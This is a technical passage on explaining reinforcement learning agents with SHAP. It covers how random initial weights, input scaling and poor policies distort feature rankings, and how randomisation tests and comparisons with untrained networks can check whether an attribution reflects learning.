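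This is a good reason not to publish an early ranking as a finding about the task, but a weaker reason to trust a late one. The trained policy in the clock example earned the maximum return, yet an irrelevant input still scored half as high as pressure. The networks that Gross and colleagues studied behaved identically, but their input rankings differed. Conclusions about the task need evidence about returns, preferably from several seeds, however long the agent has trained. Using attributions that are "true to the data" doesn't help much either. It makes the missing inputs realistic, but the scores still describe the same policy, which may have learned nothing about pressure.

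Some users do need to know about the current network. If a plant installed a badly trained controller by mistake and the pressure rose too high, investigators would want to know which inputs drove its decisions. A ranking with compressor level 1 at the top might be their most useful finding, and a method that works only on competent agents would not help them.

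## How starting weights and input scaling produce a ranking

An untrained network responds to some inputs more than others because some of its random weights happen to be larger. Inputs that vary over a wide range also move the output more than inputs that hardly vary. Together, these differences produce a feature ranking before the agent has learned anything. For a linear policy, a short calculation gives the odds that one input outranks another.

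### The odds for a random linear policy

Consider a policy of the form a = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ whose weights are independent draws from one normal distribution with mean zero. As shown earlier, input j then has a global importance of |wⱼ|dⱼ, where dⱼ, its spread, is its mean absolute distance from its average. Input 1 therefore outranks input 2 when

$$\frac{|w_2|}{|w_1|} < \frac{d_1}{d_2}.$$

Now plot the two weights as a point in a plane, with w₁ on the horizontal axis. Independent normal weights of equal variance are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the angle between the horizontal axis and the line to the point is equally likely to have any value from 0 to π/2. Input 1 wins when that angle is smaller than arctan(d₁/d₂), which gives

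$$P(\text{input 1 outranks input 2}) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{d_1}{d_2}.$$

Two inputs with equal spreads each have a 50 percent chance of outranking the other in a random policy. An input with three times the spread of another outranks it in about 80 percent of random policies, and one with ten times the spread does so in 94 percent. If two distances in metres have the same spread, converting one of them to centimetres raises its chance of ranking higher from 50 percent to more than 99 percent. Training can compensate with a smaller weight, but random weights don't depend on the units.

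With seven inputs of equal spread, each ranks first in one out of seven random networks on average, so the input that matters most for the task fails to rank first in six out of seven, or 86 percent. By symmetry, this holds for any network, linear or not, that draws its first-layer weights in the same way for every input, as long as the inputs are statistically interchangeable.

Suppose the compressor controller started as a random linear policy, with pressure sampled evenly between −0.3 and 0.3 and the forecasts and variable-speed levels sampled evenly between 0 and 1. The real network has hidden layers and a memory, it had trained for five iterations, and the pressure range comes from a different set-up, so this calculation shows only what scaling could do by itself. As before, the spreads are 0.15 for pressure and 0.25 for the others, so pressure has about a 34 percent chance of outranking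 any given one of them. The fixed-speed compressor's level is either 0 or 1, and its spread is 0.5 if the machine runs in half the states. Among all seven inputs, numerical integration puts pressure first in about 2 percent of random policies and the fixed-speed level first in about 45 percent. One of the three compressor levels ranks first in about two-thirds of the policies. On these assumptions, the early ranking that Bezold and colleagues published is close to what an analyst should expect without any learning.

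Engineers often rescale inputs before training, which removes some of this effect. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated control tasks and recommend always normalising observations, because it improved performance on nearly every task. The usual method, dividing each input by its standard deviation, doesn't quite equalise the spreads, because standard deviation and mean absolute distance treat rare values differently. After the division, an input sampled evenly over its range has a spread of 0.87, while a warning light that is on in 5 percent of states has a spread of 0.44, so the light outranks the other input in only 30 percent of random linear policies.

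### The starting part and the learned part

Training changes the weights, and the ranking gradually changes with them. Write the policy after t training steps as π₀ + Δₜ, where π₀ is the starting network and Δₜ is the learned change, meaning the difference between the two networks' outputs for each observation. Shapley values are linear, so the attribution for a sum of two functions is the sum of their attributions. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, a 2022 paper, states this property for SHAP values that draw the missing inputs from one fixed distribution. For input j in state s it gives

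$$\phi_j(\pi_t, s) = \phi_j(\pi_0, s) + \phi_j(\Delta_t, s).$$

The split is exact even for a network with many layers, because it divides the output rather than the weights. It requires the same state and background data for every term. Beechey and colleagues average over the states that the policy visits, so changing the policy also changes the averages, and the two parts no longer add up exactly.

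The two-input policy from earlier has finished weights of −1.0 for pressure and 0.5 for the forecast. Suppose its random starting weights were 0.2 and −0.6, and training moves both in a straight line. Five percent of the way along that line, the weights are 0.14 and −0.545. In the state with low pressure and high demand, the forecast's SHAP value is then −0.218, the sum of −0.240 from the starting network and +0.022 from the learned change. Pressure's value is −0.042, the sum of −0.060 and +0.018. Both values have the wrong sign, since the finished policy's values in this state are +0.2 for the forecast and +0.3 for pressure.

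The next table gives global importance over the same four states as before, for the policy and for the learned change alone.

| Training completed | Policy, pressure | Policy, forecast | Change, pressure | Change, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.030 | 0.150 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.021 | 0.136 | 0.009 | 0.014 |
| 25% | 0.015 | 0.081 | 0.045 | 0.069 |
| 50% | 0.060 | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.138 |
| 100% | 0.150 | 0.125 | 0.180 | 0.275 |

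Five percent of the way through training, the forecast still gets more than ten times as much importance from the starting network as from the learned change, so the ranking is still the one set by the random starting weights. Pressure becomes the top-ranked feature about 40 percent of the way through. Before that, its importance falls even though the policy is learning to use it, because training first has to cancel a starting weight with the wrong sign.

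A single SHAP value splits into a part from the starting network and a part from the learned change, but mean absolute importance does not. At 25 percent of training, pressure has an importance of 0.030 in the starting network and 0.045 in the learned change, but only 0.015 in the policy. At one sixth of training, the two parts cancel exactly and pressure's importance is zero. The policy's importance for an input can lie anywhere between the difference of the two parts' importances and their sum. An analyst therefore can't isolate what an agent has learned by subtracting the starting network's importances from a checkpoint's. The analyst has to subtract the SHAP values state by state, before taking absolute values.

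Even a correct subtraction can give a misleading ranking. In the last row of the table, the forecast ranks first by learned change, but pressure ranks first in the finished policy. Training moved the forecast's weight by 1.1, but 0.6 of that only cancelled the starting value of −0.6. The learned change measures how far training moved each input's effect, including such corrections, rather than how much the finished policy depends on that input.

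Input scaling affects the learned part too. In a linear policy trained by plain gradient descent, each update to a weight is proportional to the value of its input. If an engineer halves the scale of an input, the first update to its weight is half as large. That update is then multiplied by an input half as large, so the importance of the first change falls to a quarter. Adam, an optimiser often used with PPO, adjusts for the size of each gradient, and its first step moves every weight by nearly the same amount. The first learned change in a linear policy then ranks the inputs purely by their spread. A widely spread input therefore has an advantage in both the starting network and the first updates, whether or not the task needs it.

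With enough training, the part of an attribution that comes from the starting weights can become negligible. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) compared the input gradients of image classifiers before and after training on four benchmarks. The gradients after training were at least ten times as large and had no correlation with the earlier ones, so the paper concludes that random initialisation has little role in them. But those classifiers were trained until their error was close to zero, so the result is little evidence of how fast the starting part fades, or whether it fades at all in an agent whose training fails.

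### Small output layers and tall bars

Many reinforcement learning programs start with a very small output layer. Andrychowicz and colleagues recommend making its weights 100 times smaller, so that the first actions hardly depend on the observation. This change alone improved performance by 66 percent on Humanoid, a task in which a simulated figure learns to walk. By default, PPO in the widely used library Stable-Baselines3 gives the policy's output layer a scale of 0.01 and the hidden layers a scale of √2, according to *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). *PolicyFlow* (2026) sets the output layer to zero, which worked best of three schemes on a four-legged robot task. With a zero output layer, the network's starting attributions are all zero, so any ranking at a later checkpoint comes from training.

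Agents don't all use the same initialisation scheme. *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (2020) sampled 5,000 random states and plotted the first actions of several algorithms. For TD3, which adds little noise to its actions, the initialisation scheme greatly changed the distribution of those actions. Analysts therefore need to know the scheme before they conclude that the starting weights produced an early ranking.

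Starting the output layer with small weights shrinks the part of every attribution that comes from the starting weights by the same factor, so learning overtakes it much sooner. For example, if 128 units feed an output layer with a scale of 0.01, a typical weight in that layer is about 0.0009. At a learning rate of 0.0001, Adam could move a weight that far in about nine steps, provided the gradients keep pointing the same way. One PPO iteration usually has many more steps than that. The compressor study used this learning rate, but its table of settings doesn't include the output layer's starting scale. If that scale was small, the ranking after five iterations is less likely to come from "initialization bias" and more likely to come from noise or input scaling in the first updates.

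Shrinking the attributions does not change their order, however. If the starting weights in the worked example are multiplied by 0.01, the importances become 0.0003 for pressure and 0.0015 for the forecast. Many charts divide both scores by the larger one, which gives bars of 0.2 and 1.0, the same as before the shrinking. Yet both inputs now have almost no effect on the policy's actions. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that random variation in the first actions worked best with a standard deviation of 0.5 on four of their five tasks, and this standard deviation is more than 300 times the forecast's score.

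Researchers who explain image classifiers have the same problem. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) points out that heat maps look equally strong when each has its own colour scale, even if their values differ drastically. It recommends normalising the whole set by one value, preferably the 99th percentile, which outliers affect less than the maximum. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) also objects to dividing by the maximum, because the maximum varies a lot from sample to sample and the division removes information needed to compare networks. Plotting checkpoints of one agent on a shared axis will likewise make a barely trained policy's bars visibly short if its responses are weak.

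Estimation noise can also easily reorder tiny scores. Most SHAP software estimates its values from random samples, and *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) develops tests of whether the top inputs in such an estimate are really the top ones. These tests would detect a ranking that depends on the sampling but not one that depends on the starting weights, because the latter is a real property of the network, and with enough samples even a difference of 0.0001 becomes statistically significant.

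Retraining with a new seed also reorders inputs with small scores. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared global SHAP rankings of 47 inputs across 190 pairs of seeds. For two kinds of tree-based model, the full rankings had average correlations of only 0.76 to 0.79, because many inputs had scores near zero and their order was mostly noise. The top five inputs were more stable for these models, but for a basic neural network, two seeds typically shared only two or three of their top five. These models were trained and had some clearly important inputs. In an agent that has just started training, every input may have a score near zero, including the one with the tallest bar.

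### Unusual states and single actions

The spread dⱼ depends on which states the analyst explains, and a poor policy can lead an agent into unusual ones. A household robot that drives into a wall and stays there sees almost the same image at every step. The image then has almost no spread and scores close to zero, however large its weights are.

An input can also look more important under a bad policy than under a good one. Suppose an early compressor policy has a pressure weight of 0.2 and controls the pressure so badly that its spread is 0.3. Pressure then scores 0.06. A trained policy with a weight of −1.0 might keep the spread to only 0.02, so pressure scores 0.02. The trained policy responds five times as strongly to pressure, but its score is a third as high because a good controller reduces variation in the quantity it controls. If both policies are explained on the same states, pressure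 scores higher for the trained policy.

*The Attribution Impossibility*, a 2026 paper on ordinary prediction models, gives some idea of how much shared states help. The order of 37 percent of input pairs was unstable across seeds when each seed had its own split into training and test data, compared with 23 percent when 50 models used the same training and test data. Some of that drop may come from the shared training data, so sharing only the test data could help less. Reinforcement learning agents may well differ more from one another, since each one generates its own states.

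Qian and colleagues trained the single-action *Ms. Pac-Man* agent with A2C, another policy-learning algorithm. It chose the same action in all 173,506 of its recorded states, and their A2C agent for *RoadRunner* also chose a single action in all 278,159 of its states. For these agents, the SHAP values are exactly zero if the analyst explains the number of the chosen action. If the analyst explains an action's probability instead, small values can remain, because the probability can vary slightly without changing which action is most likely.

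Checking how well a simpler model matches such a policy doesn't reveal the problem. Qian and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each agent, and for these two the tree was a single leaf that always gave the same action. It matched the policy perfectly, and they rightly treat that agreement as uninformative. Counting how often the agent takes each action requires almost no effort and reveals the fault immediately.

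Networks can behave this way before any training. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, proved that some untrained classifiers assign nearly all their inputs to one class, even when the data treat the classes identically. A policy that picks the highest of several action scores works in the same way. Each score has an average over the data, which depends on the random weights, and it varies around that average from state to state. Their measure of the bias is

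$$\gamma = \frac{\text{variance of the average score over random weights}}{\text{variance of the score over the data}}.$$

When γ is large, the actions' average scores are far apart compared with how much the scores vary across inputs, so the same action scores highest on almost every input. Activation functions such as ReLU can cause this bias, more layers amplify it, and inputs that aren't centred on zero can both cause and amplify it.

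For example, a linear policy might have two actions, zero biases and many independent inputs, each sampled evenly from 0 to 1. Each input then has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 1/12, so γ, the squared average divided by the variance, is 0.25 ÷ (1/12) = 3. By this calculation, about 46 percent of random policies choose the same action in more than 90 percent of states. Subtracting 0.5 from every input would reduce γ to zero.

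SHAP values don't show this bias, because the average output goes into the base value. Two policies can have identical attributions for both action scores even though one switches between the actions and the other always takes the same one. Small starting weights in the output layer don't remove the bias. They make the action probabilities nearly equal, so the agent appears to act at random while it samples from them. But one action may still have the highest probability in almost every state, and the agent will take it almost every time once the analyst makes it choose the most likely action. The A2C agents had already been trained, so the fact that each took only one action is not direct evidence of a starting bias. Counting actions at the first checkpoint would have tested for one.

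### Seed-specific and architectural bias

In the linear model, averaging over seeds removes seed-specific bias but not the bias from input scaling. The expected importance of input j is √(2/π)·σ·dⱼ, where σ is the standard deviation of the starting weights and dⱼ is the spread of the input. Inputs of equal spread therefore tend towards a tie as the number of seeds grows, because different seeds give different inputs the higher score and these differences average out. If the spreads are 0.15 and 0.25, however, the ratio of the average scores approaches 0.6, and adding more seeds does not remove this difference.

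Averaging over seeds also reduces noise slowly. The absolute value of a single random weight has a standard deviation of about 76 percent of its mean, so the average of five seeds still has a standard error of 34 percent of the mean. Separating spreads of 0.15 and 0.25 by two standard errors takes about 20 seeds.

A network's design can create a lasting bias of the same kind. *MAEA* (Jain, Tamarapalli and colleagues, 2023), an early study of robot policies, measured such a bias while analysing four networks for household tasks such as making coffee. Each network receives a camera image, a written instruction and the robot's previous action, and was trained on recorded demonstrations instead of rewards. The researchers multiplied gradients by inputs at the layer where a network combines the three kinds of information, and converted the results into percentages. They did the same for randomly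 initialised versions of each network, with five seeds per architecture.

| Network | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Mostly previous action | Fairly balanced, image ahead |
| MOCA | Mostly previous action | Instruction slightly ahead |
| ET | Previous action and image, very little instruction | Image far ahead |
| HiTUT | Balanced | Fairly balanced, image ahead |

The untrained networks clearly weighted some inputs more than others, and which inputs they favoured depended on the architecture. An analyst who explained an early checkpoint of MOCA might conclude that household robots mainly repeat their actions, when the network's design already favoured the previous action before training. Most of the policies often failed and got stuck, for instance facing a wall, so Jain and colleagues used states from expert demonstrations to avoid such unusual states.

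The number of features in each internal vector could explain part of these preferences. Jain and colleagues combined the scores within each kind of input by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, and deliberately did not correct for the number of features. If a network represents the image with 512 features and the previous action with 64, and all the features have similar weights and values, the image's total will be about √8, or 2.8, times the action's, which is 74 percent of the sum of the two. With so many features in each group, this share would hardly vary across five seeds, so averaging them would barely change it.

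Jain and colleagues interpret the shares before training as the bias of the architecture, and compare them with the shares after training to find the bias that the data introduced. The comparison is useful, but subtracting one set of shares from the other doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of the data. The shares are calculated from the sizes of vectors, which, like mean absolute importance, do not split into a starting part and a learned part. Jain and colleagues also note that the better-performing networks had more even shares before training. That pattern could easily be a coincidence, because they compared only four networks, which differ in many other ways.

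Architecture can also determine how strong a bias is while the seed determines its direction. In *Where You Place the Norm Matters*, Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2025) studied layers that rescale the signals inside a network. Untrained classifiers with these layers after the activation function divided their guesses about evenly between the classes. When the layers came before it, the classifiers often strongly favoured one class, which varied at random between seeds. Both designs look neutral when averaged over many seeds, even though almost every network of the second design is heavily biased. Averaging over untrained networks can therefore show what an architecture tends to favour, but finding out what an agent's seed favoured requires that agent's own starting network.

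## Comparing an agent with randomised and untrained networks

Analysts can use networks with random weights to check both an attribution method and an agent. If a method's scores stay the same after random weights replace the learned ones, the scores can't describe what the network learned. To check the agent, analysts compare its feature ranking with the rankings from untrained copies of its network. If they are much the same, the agent's ranking is no evidence of learning. An agent can fail this check even when SHAP passes the first one, because an accurate method also describes an untrained network accurately.

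### Randomising a network layer by layer

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the check on methods. They worked with image classifiers, where an attribution takes the form of a saliency map, a picture showing the score of every pixel. Their test has four steps:

1. Compute the map for an image using the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random ones and compute the map again.
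3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

For Inception v3, a large network that classifies photographs, this took 17 stages. A variant of the test randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained, which helps locate the layers a method depends on.

The main similarity measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Adebayo and colleagues computed it for both the signed scores and their absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images, and the correlation between the maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which describe the directions of edges.

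The plain gradient passed the test because its maps changed with the weights. Guided backpropagation failed. It sets negative values to zero as it passes the gradient back through the network, which produces cleaner pictures, but its maps did not change on any of the networks, even after every learned weight had been replaced with a random one. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines in a picture without using a model. A user who saw the outline of a bird in such a map might conclude that the network had recognised the bird by its shape, but a random network would have given the same outline.

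For some methods, the result depended on whether the scores kept their signs. Integrated gradients, for example, averages the slope along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the result by the input. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers, the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost immediately, but the correlation between absolute scores stayed high and the bird remained visible. This happened because randomising the network doesn't change the input, so after the multiplication bright pixels keep large scores and only their signs change. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that multiplying by the input makes maps similar whatever the weights. They add that conclusions from images do not transfer directly to text, so such conclusions may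 not transfer directly to sensor readings either.

The same effect can occur in a policy's feature ranking, because SHAP values also grow with an input's distance from its average and global importance discards the sign. If one input has three times the spread of another, it ranks higher in about 79.5 percent of random linear policies, by the formula given earlier. Two unrelated random policies therefore put the pair in the same order about 67 percent of the time (0.795² + 0.205²). With a tenfold difference in spread, they agree 88 percent of the time. A ranking can therefore stay the same after randomisation even though the SHAP values reflect the weights exactly. To test SHAP on a policy, an analyst should compare the signed values state by state.

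*Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) randomised the last fully connected layer of a network and compared the explanations before and after. The rank correlation was 0.11 for SHAP, 0.30 for the gradient and 0.49 for a method that leaves out one input at a time. A low correlation would be expected for SHAP because it uses only the network's outputs, so any change in the weights that alters those outputs will generally alter the SHAP values too.

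### Methods that ignore the later layers

Guided backpropagation is one of several methods that replace the gradient with custom rules for passing a score from the output back to the inputs. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) tested eight of these methods on 200 images. Except for DeepLIFT, the methods gave explanations that did not depend on the weights of the later layers. One method produced almost identical maps for the "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" scores in the same photograph.

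Many of these rules pass back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that a long product of such matrices generally approaches a matrix of rank 1. A rank-1 matrix maps every vector onto the same line, so the output layer can change only the scale or sign of the map.

This can happen within a few layers. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60 percent of its score to the unit directly below and 40 percent to the other. A score that starts entirely on the left output splits 60:40 after one layer, 52:48 after two and 50.4:49.6 after three. A score that starts entirely on the right output splits 49.6:50.4 after three layers, so the explanations for two different actions are almost the same. DeepLIFT avoids this because it lets positive and negative scores mix. When Sixt and colleagues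 removed the mixing, DeepLIFT failed in the same way. They note that gradients and methods that treat the network as a black box, such as SHAP, don't have the problem.

Recent work has tried to explain these failures but has not overturned them. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that such maps show the input information a network uses in its decision, rather than scoring each input. If so, they may still be useful pictures, but an engineer shouldn't use them to rank sensors. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a reporting checklist, lists custom backpropagation rules, which typically lead to failed sanity checks, among the hidden choices that commonly cause trouble.

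### The test on four Atari agents

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran the layer-by-layer test on reinforcement learning agents. They trained one agent on each of four video games: *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Space Invaders*, *Frostbite* and *Breakout*. The agents were deep Q-networks, which output a q-value for every action, an estimate of the return after taking it. They tested five perturbation methods on 1,000 states per game, with the same similarity measures as Adebayo and colleagues. They also compared each map with an inverted copy and kept the higher similarity, so that a change of sign alone would not count as a response.

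Most of the methods clearly depended on the learned weights. The main exception was Noise Sensitivity, the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues described earlier, whose maps changed little when the output layer was randomised. This is a serious weakness because the output layer turns the network's internal signals into a choice of action. Occlusion Sensitivity, a very similar method that covers patches of the screen instead of blurring them, did much better.

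The two methods differ both in how they alter the image and in how they calculate importance. Huber and colleagues changed one at a time. Covering patches in black instead of blurring them made hardly any difference. Changing the calculation increased the dependence on the output layer enormously. If I is the game image and I′ the image with an altered patch around pixel λ, the original score is

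$$S(\lambda) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(I) - \pi(I') \rVert^2,$$

where π(I) is the list of q-values for all the actions. The replacement is, up to a constant,

$$S(\lambda) = q(I) - q(I'),$$

where q is the q-value of the chosen action alone. Huber and colleagues think that the original fails because it takes every action into account and so picks up a general disturbance in the output layer.

When only the output layer has been randomised, patches that had a high original score before tend to have a high one again. Let Δh be the change that a patch causes in the last hidden layer. If the output layer has m actions and independent random weights with mean zero and variance σ², the expected value of the original score is ½mσ²‖Δh‖². This depends on the patch only through the size of Δh, which is unchanged because the hidden layer still has its learned weights. The replacement score averages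 zero under random output weights and is as likely to be negative as positive, so it keeps much less of the original order.

However, the repair both dropped the other actions and restored the sign of the difference by no longer squaring it. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, keeping the sign was enough for integrated gradients to pass a test it had appeared to fail. Squaring the change in the chosen action's q-value would separate the two effects, but Huber and colleagues did not report such a version.

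LIME divides the screen into regions and fits a simple model to the effect of hiding them. Its maps for the trained and randomised networks differed enough to pass by rank correlation and SSIM, but were very similar by HOG. Huber and colleagues attribute this similarity to the measure rather than to LIME, because all LIME maps of a given state use the same regions, and the hard borders between regions produce the same edges whatever the scores are. For an agent with seven sensor readings there are no edges to compare, and rank correlation is the only one of these measures that makes sense.

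Huber and colleagues chose two games that deep Q-networks play very well, *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*, and two that they play badly, *Frostbite* and *Ms. Pac-Man*. Their chart averages over the four games, so it doesn't show whether the methods responded differently to the weaker agents. The test only requires weights that affect the output, so it can check a method on a checkpoint from any stage of training. Passing wouldn't mean that the checkpoint's ranking reflects anything the agent has learned. For example, SHAP would pass the test on the compressor controller after five iterations if the SHAP values changed along with the weights.

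### Objections to the randomisation test

A method can also give similar maps for a trained and a random network because both networks respond to the same part of the input. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that pictures of handwritten digits contain nothing but the digit, so a correct map could highlight it for both networks. They built tasks where a correct map should differ between the two. In one, the network has to tell whether the bottom half of a digit is missing. In another, each image contains two photographs side by side, and only one determines the label. On these tasks, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks.

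This shows that guided backpropagation depends on the weights to some extent, but not that the method is sound. The trained and random networks in these experiments differed in every layer, so a method that responds only to the early layers could pass. Sixt and colleagues found that guided backpropagation ignores the later layers, and the new tasks did not test those layers separately. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation has to depend on the model, but they conclude that this requirement, even when properly tested, may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

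Their point about tasks also applies to control. If a plant's pressure readings vary far more than its other inputs, a random policy and a well-trained one may both depend mostly on pressure. SHAP would then give similar input rankings for both policies, and both rankings would be correct.

A method can also pass the randomisation test for a bad reason. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* proved that maps of pure noise get nearly the best possible SSIM score, since two noisy maps don't resemble each other. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so this test makes them look better than they are. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient when the same paper instead hid parts of the image and measured the effect on the output. The paper also shows why a good explanation should change only partly when the top layers are randomised. If the lower layers ignore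 part of the input, the layers above can't respond to it, so its attribution score should stay near zero throughout.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two repairs. The first averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, and randomises layers starting from the input so that no learned early layers are left beneath random ones. The gradient methods then looked worse, as expected if noise had been helping them, but the overall comparison changed little. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

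The second repair avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more disordered the map becomes when the whole network is random:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where e is the original map, ê is the map for the random network, and ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores, which is high when the scores spread evenly over many different values. A positive q means that the map lost structure. By this measure, no method came out on top across all the networks and datasets that Hedström and colleagues tested. The measure suits images with thousands of pixels. With only seven inputs, the histogram contains seven values and its entropy depends heavily on where the bins fall, so comparing signed SHAP values is probably more informative for a small controller.

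### Testing findings against untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found parts of its brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had deliberately skipped the usual correction for testing thousands of brain locations at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of neural networks carry a similar risk of false findings, because many methods return convincing results even for networks with random weights. It proposes treating each finding as a statistical claim and testing it against networks known to have learned nothing relevant.

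The test requires a statistic T that measures the strength of the finding. The analyst computes it for the real network and for B randomised networks, and then calculates

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

The numerator is the number of randomised networks that do at least as well as the real one, plus one for the real network itself. If the real network were no different from the others, it would be equally likely to have any rank, so a p-value of 0.05 or less would occur at most 5 percent of the time. With B randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B+1), which is about 0.048 for 20 networks and 0.0099 for 100.

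*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes, simple classifiers that predict some property from a network's internal activations. The first experiment used probes on BERT, a language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than random guessing, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on 100 copies with random weights. When probes were used to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers gave better results than the random copies. A third experiment predicted the coordinates of places from their names. The final layers of the trained model clearly did better than versions with random weights in the main layers, but the word embeddings, the vectors that the model receives as input, already explained about 45 percent of the variation in the coordinates.

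A probe that works correctly can still score highly on a random network, because much of the information about parts of speech is already in the words and remains after they pass through random layers. Random guessing is therefore a poor baseline for measuring what a model has learned. Likewise, an untrained policy really does respond to pressure, so a trained agent's feature ranking is evidence of learning only if it differs from the untrained policy's.

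Some measures can distinguish random networks from trained ones even when others can't. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's activations down into many features, few of them active at once. A second language model described each feature and then used the description to identify where the feature was active. In many settings, this worked about as well for models with random weights as for trained ones. A different measure did separate them. Features in the random models tended to respond to just one or a few words, whereas features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range.

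Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, ran a similar control and got the opposite result. Their method uses only the signs of a language model's internal values to detect concepts such as animals or emotions. It detected nearly all of about 175 concepts in trained models, but only 0, 0 and 11 in random versions of three models. They used a single random seed, and with one comparison network the formal test can't give a p-value below 1/2. The gap is so large that more seeds would probably confirm it. But because sparse autoencoders gave the opposite result, an analyst can't assume how random networks will behave under a new method or measure, and has to run the comparison.

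### The test for a compressor policy

Bezold and colleagues did not compare their compressor controller with untrained copies. This test would be easy to run and could help show whether the trained agent's dependence on pressure differs from that of a random network.

1. Fix the states to explain, the background data, the output and the contents of the network's memory, so that every network receives the same treatment.
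2. Choose the statistic before looking at the results. Here, T is the global importance of pressure divided by the total for all seven inputs.
3. Build 19 untrained copies with the agent's architecture and initialisation scheme, giving each a new seed, and compute T for each of them.
4. Count the copies with a T at least as high as the agent's, add 1, and divide by 20.

For the trained agent with three forecasts, the published SHAP scores are 1.00 for pressure and 1.90 in total, so T is 0.53. All 19 copies seem very likely to score lower, because fewer than one random policy in 10,000 would give pressure such a large share under the assumptions used earlier for random linear policies. If they all do, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, the smallest that 19 copies can give.

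The most striking feature of the checkpoint from iteration five was that a compressor level ranked first. On the same assumptions, this happens in about two-thirds of random policies, so about 13 of the 19 copies should show it too, giving a p-value of about 14/20, or 0.7. The early agent might still have learned something, but the top of its chart would be no evidence of that.

Untrained copies require only the computation of their SHAP values, so there is little reason to stop at 19. With 19 copies, a single one that matches the agent raises the p-value to 0.10. If 1 percent of random networks would match the agent, at least one of the 19 will do so 17 percent of the time. With 99 copies, the p-value exceeds 0.05 only if five or more match, which would happen less than 1 percent of the time at that same rate. Jain and colleagues compared their household-robot policies with five untrained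 versions of each architecture, which would allow a p-value no lower than 1/6.

An engineer who looks at the ranking and then tests the top input will find differences too often. Testing all seven inputs at the 5 percent level would produce at least one false alarm about 30 percent of the time if the tests were independent. A simple correction is to divide the 5 percent by seven, but reaching that level takes at least 139 untrained copies. Another solution is to define T as the share of whichever input ranks first and compute it the same way for every copy.

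The size of the attributions is a poor statistic for this comparison. If the output layer starts with very small weights, almost any training makes the attributions larger than those of the untrained copies, whether or not the agent learned anything useful. Shares of the total attribution avoid this problem, but they are undefined if the output layer starts at exactly zero, because all the untrained attributions are then zero.

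For attributions, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests a statistic that measures how well the scores match the actual effects of changing the inputs. This helps check an explanation's accuracy, but it wouldn't show whether a policy has learned anything. SHAP can describe a random network as accurately as a trained one, so even an excellent controller might not score better than its untrained copies.

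### Other comparison networks

The untrained copies show the SHAP values that a typical random initialisation produces. To see how training changed the agent's own values, they can be compared state by state with those from its network at iteration zero. This comparison gives no p-value, because the agent has only one initial network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists partly trained checkpoints as possible comparisons, and stresses that each kind of comparison network tests something different. For example, an engineer could compare the finished compressor agent with the iteration-five checkpoints from 19 other runs. If pressure's share were higher in the finished agent than in all of them, the later training had probably increased it. Nineteen checkpoints from one run would not work, because they share starting weights and much of their experience.

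An agent's weights can also move away from their random starting values without the agent learning its task, and neither kind of comparison rules this out. Adebayo and colleagues studied a similar problem by training classifiers on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 percent of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Their gradient maps differed substantially from those of properly trained networks, but their integrated gradients maps still showed the digit clearly enough that an analyst might have taken them for legitimate explanations.

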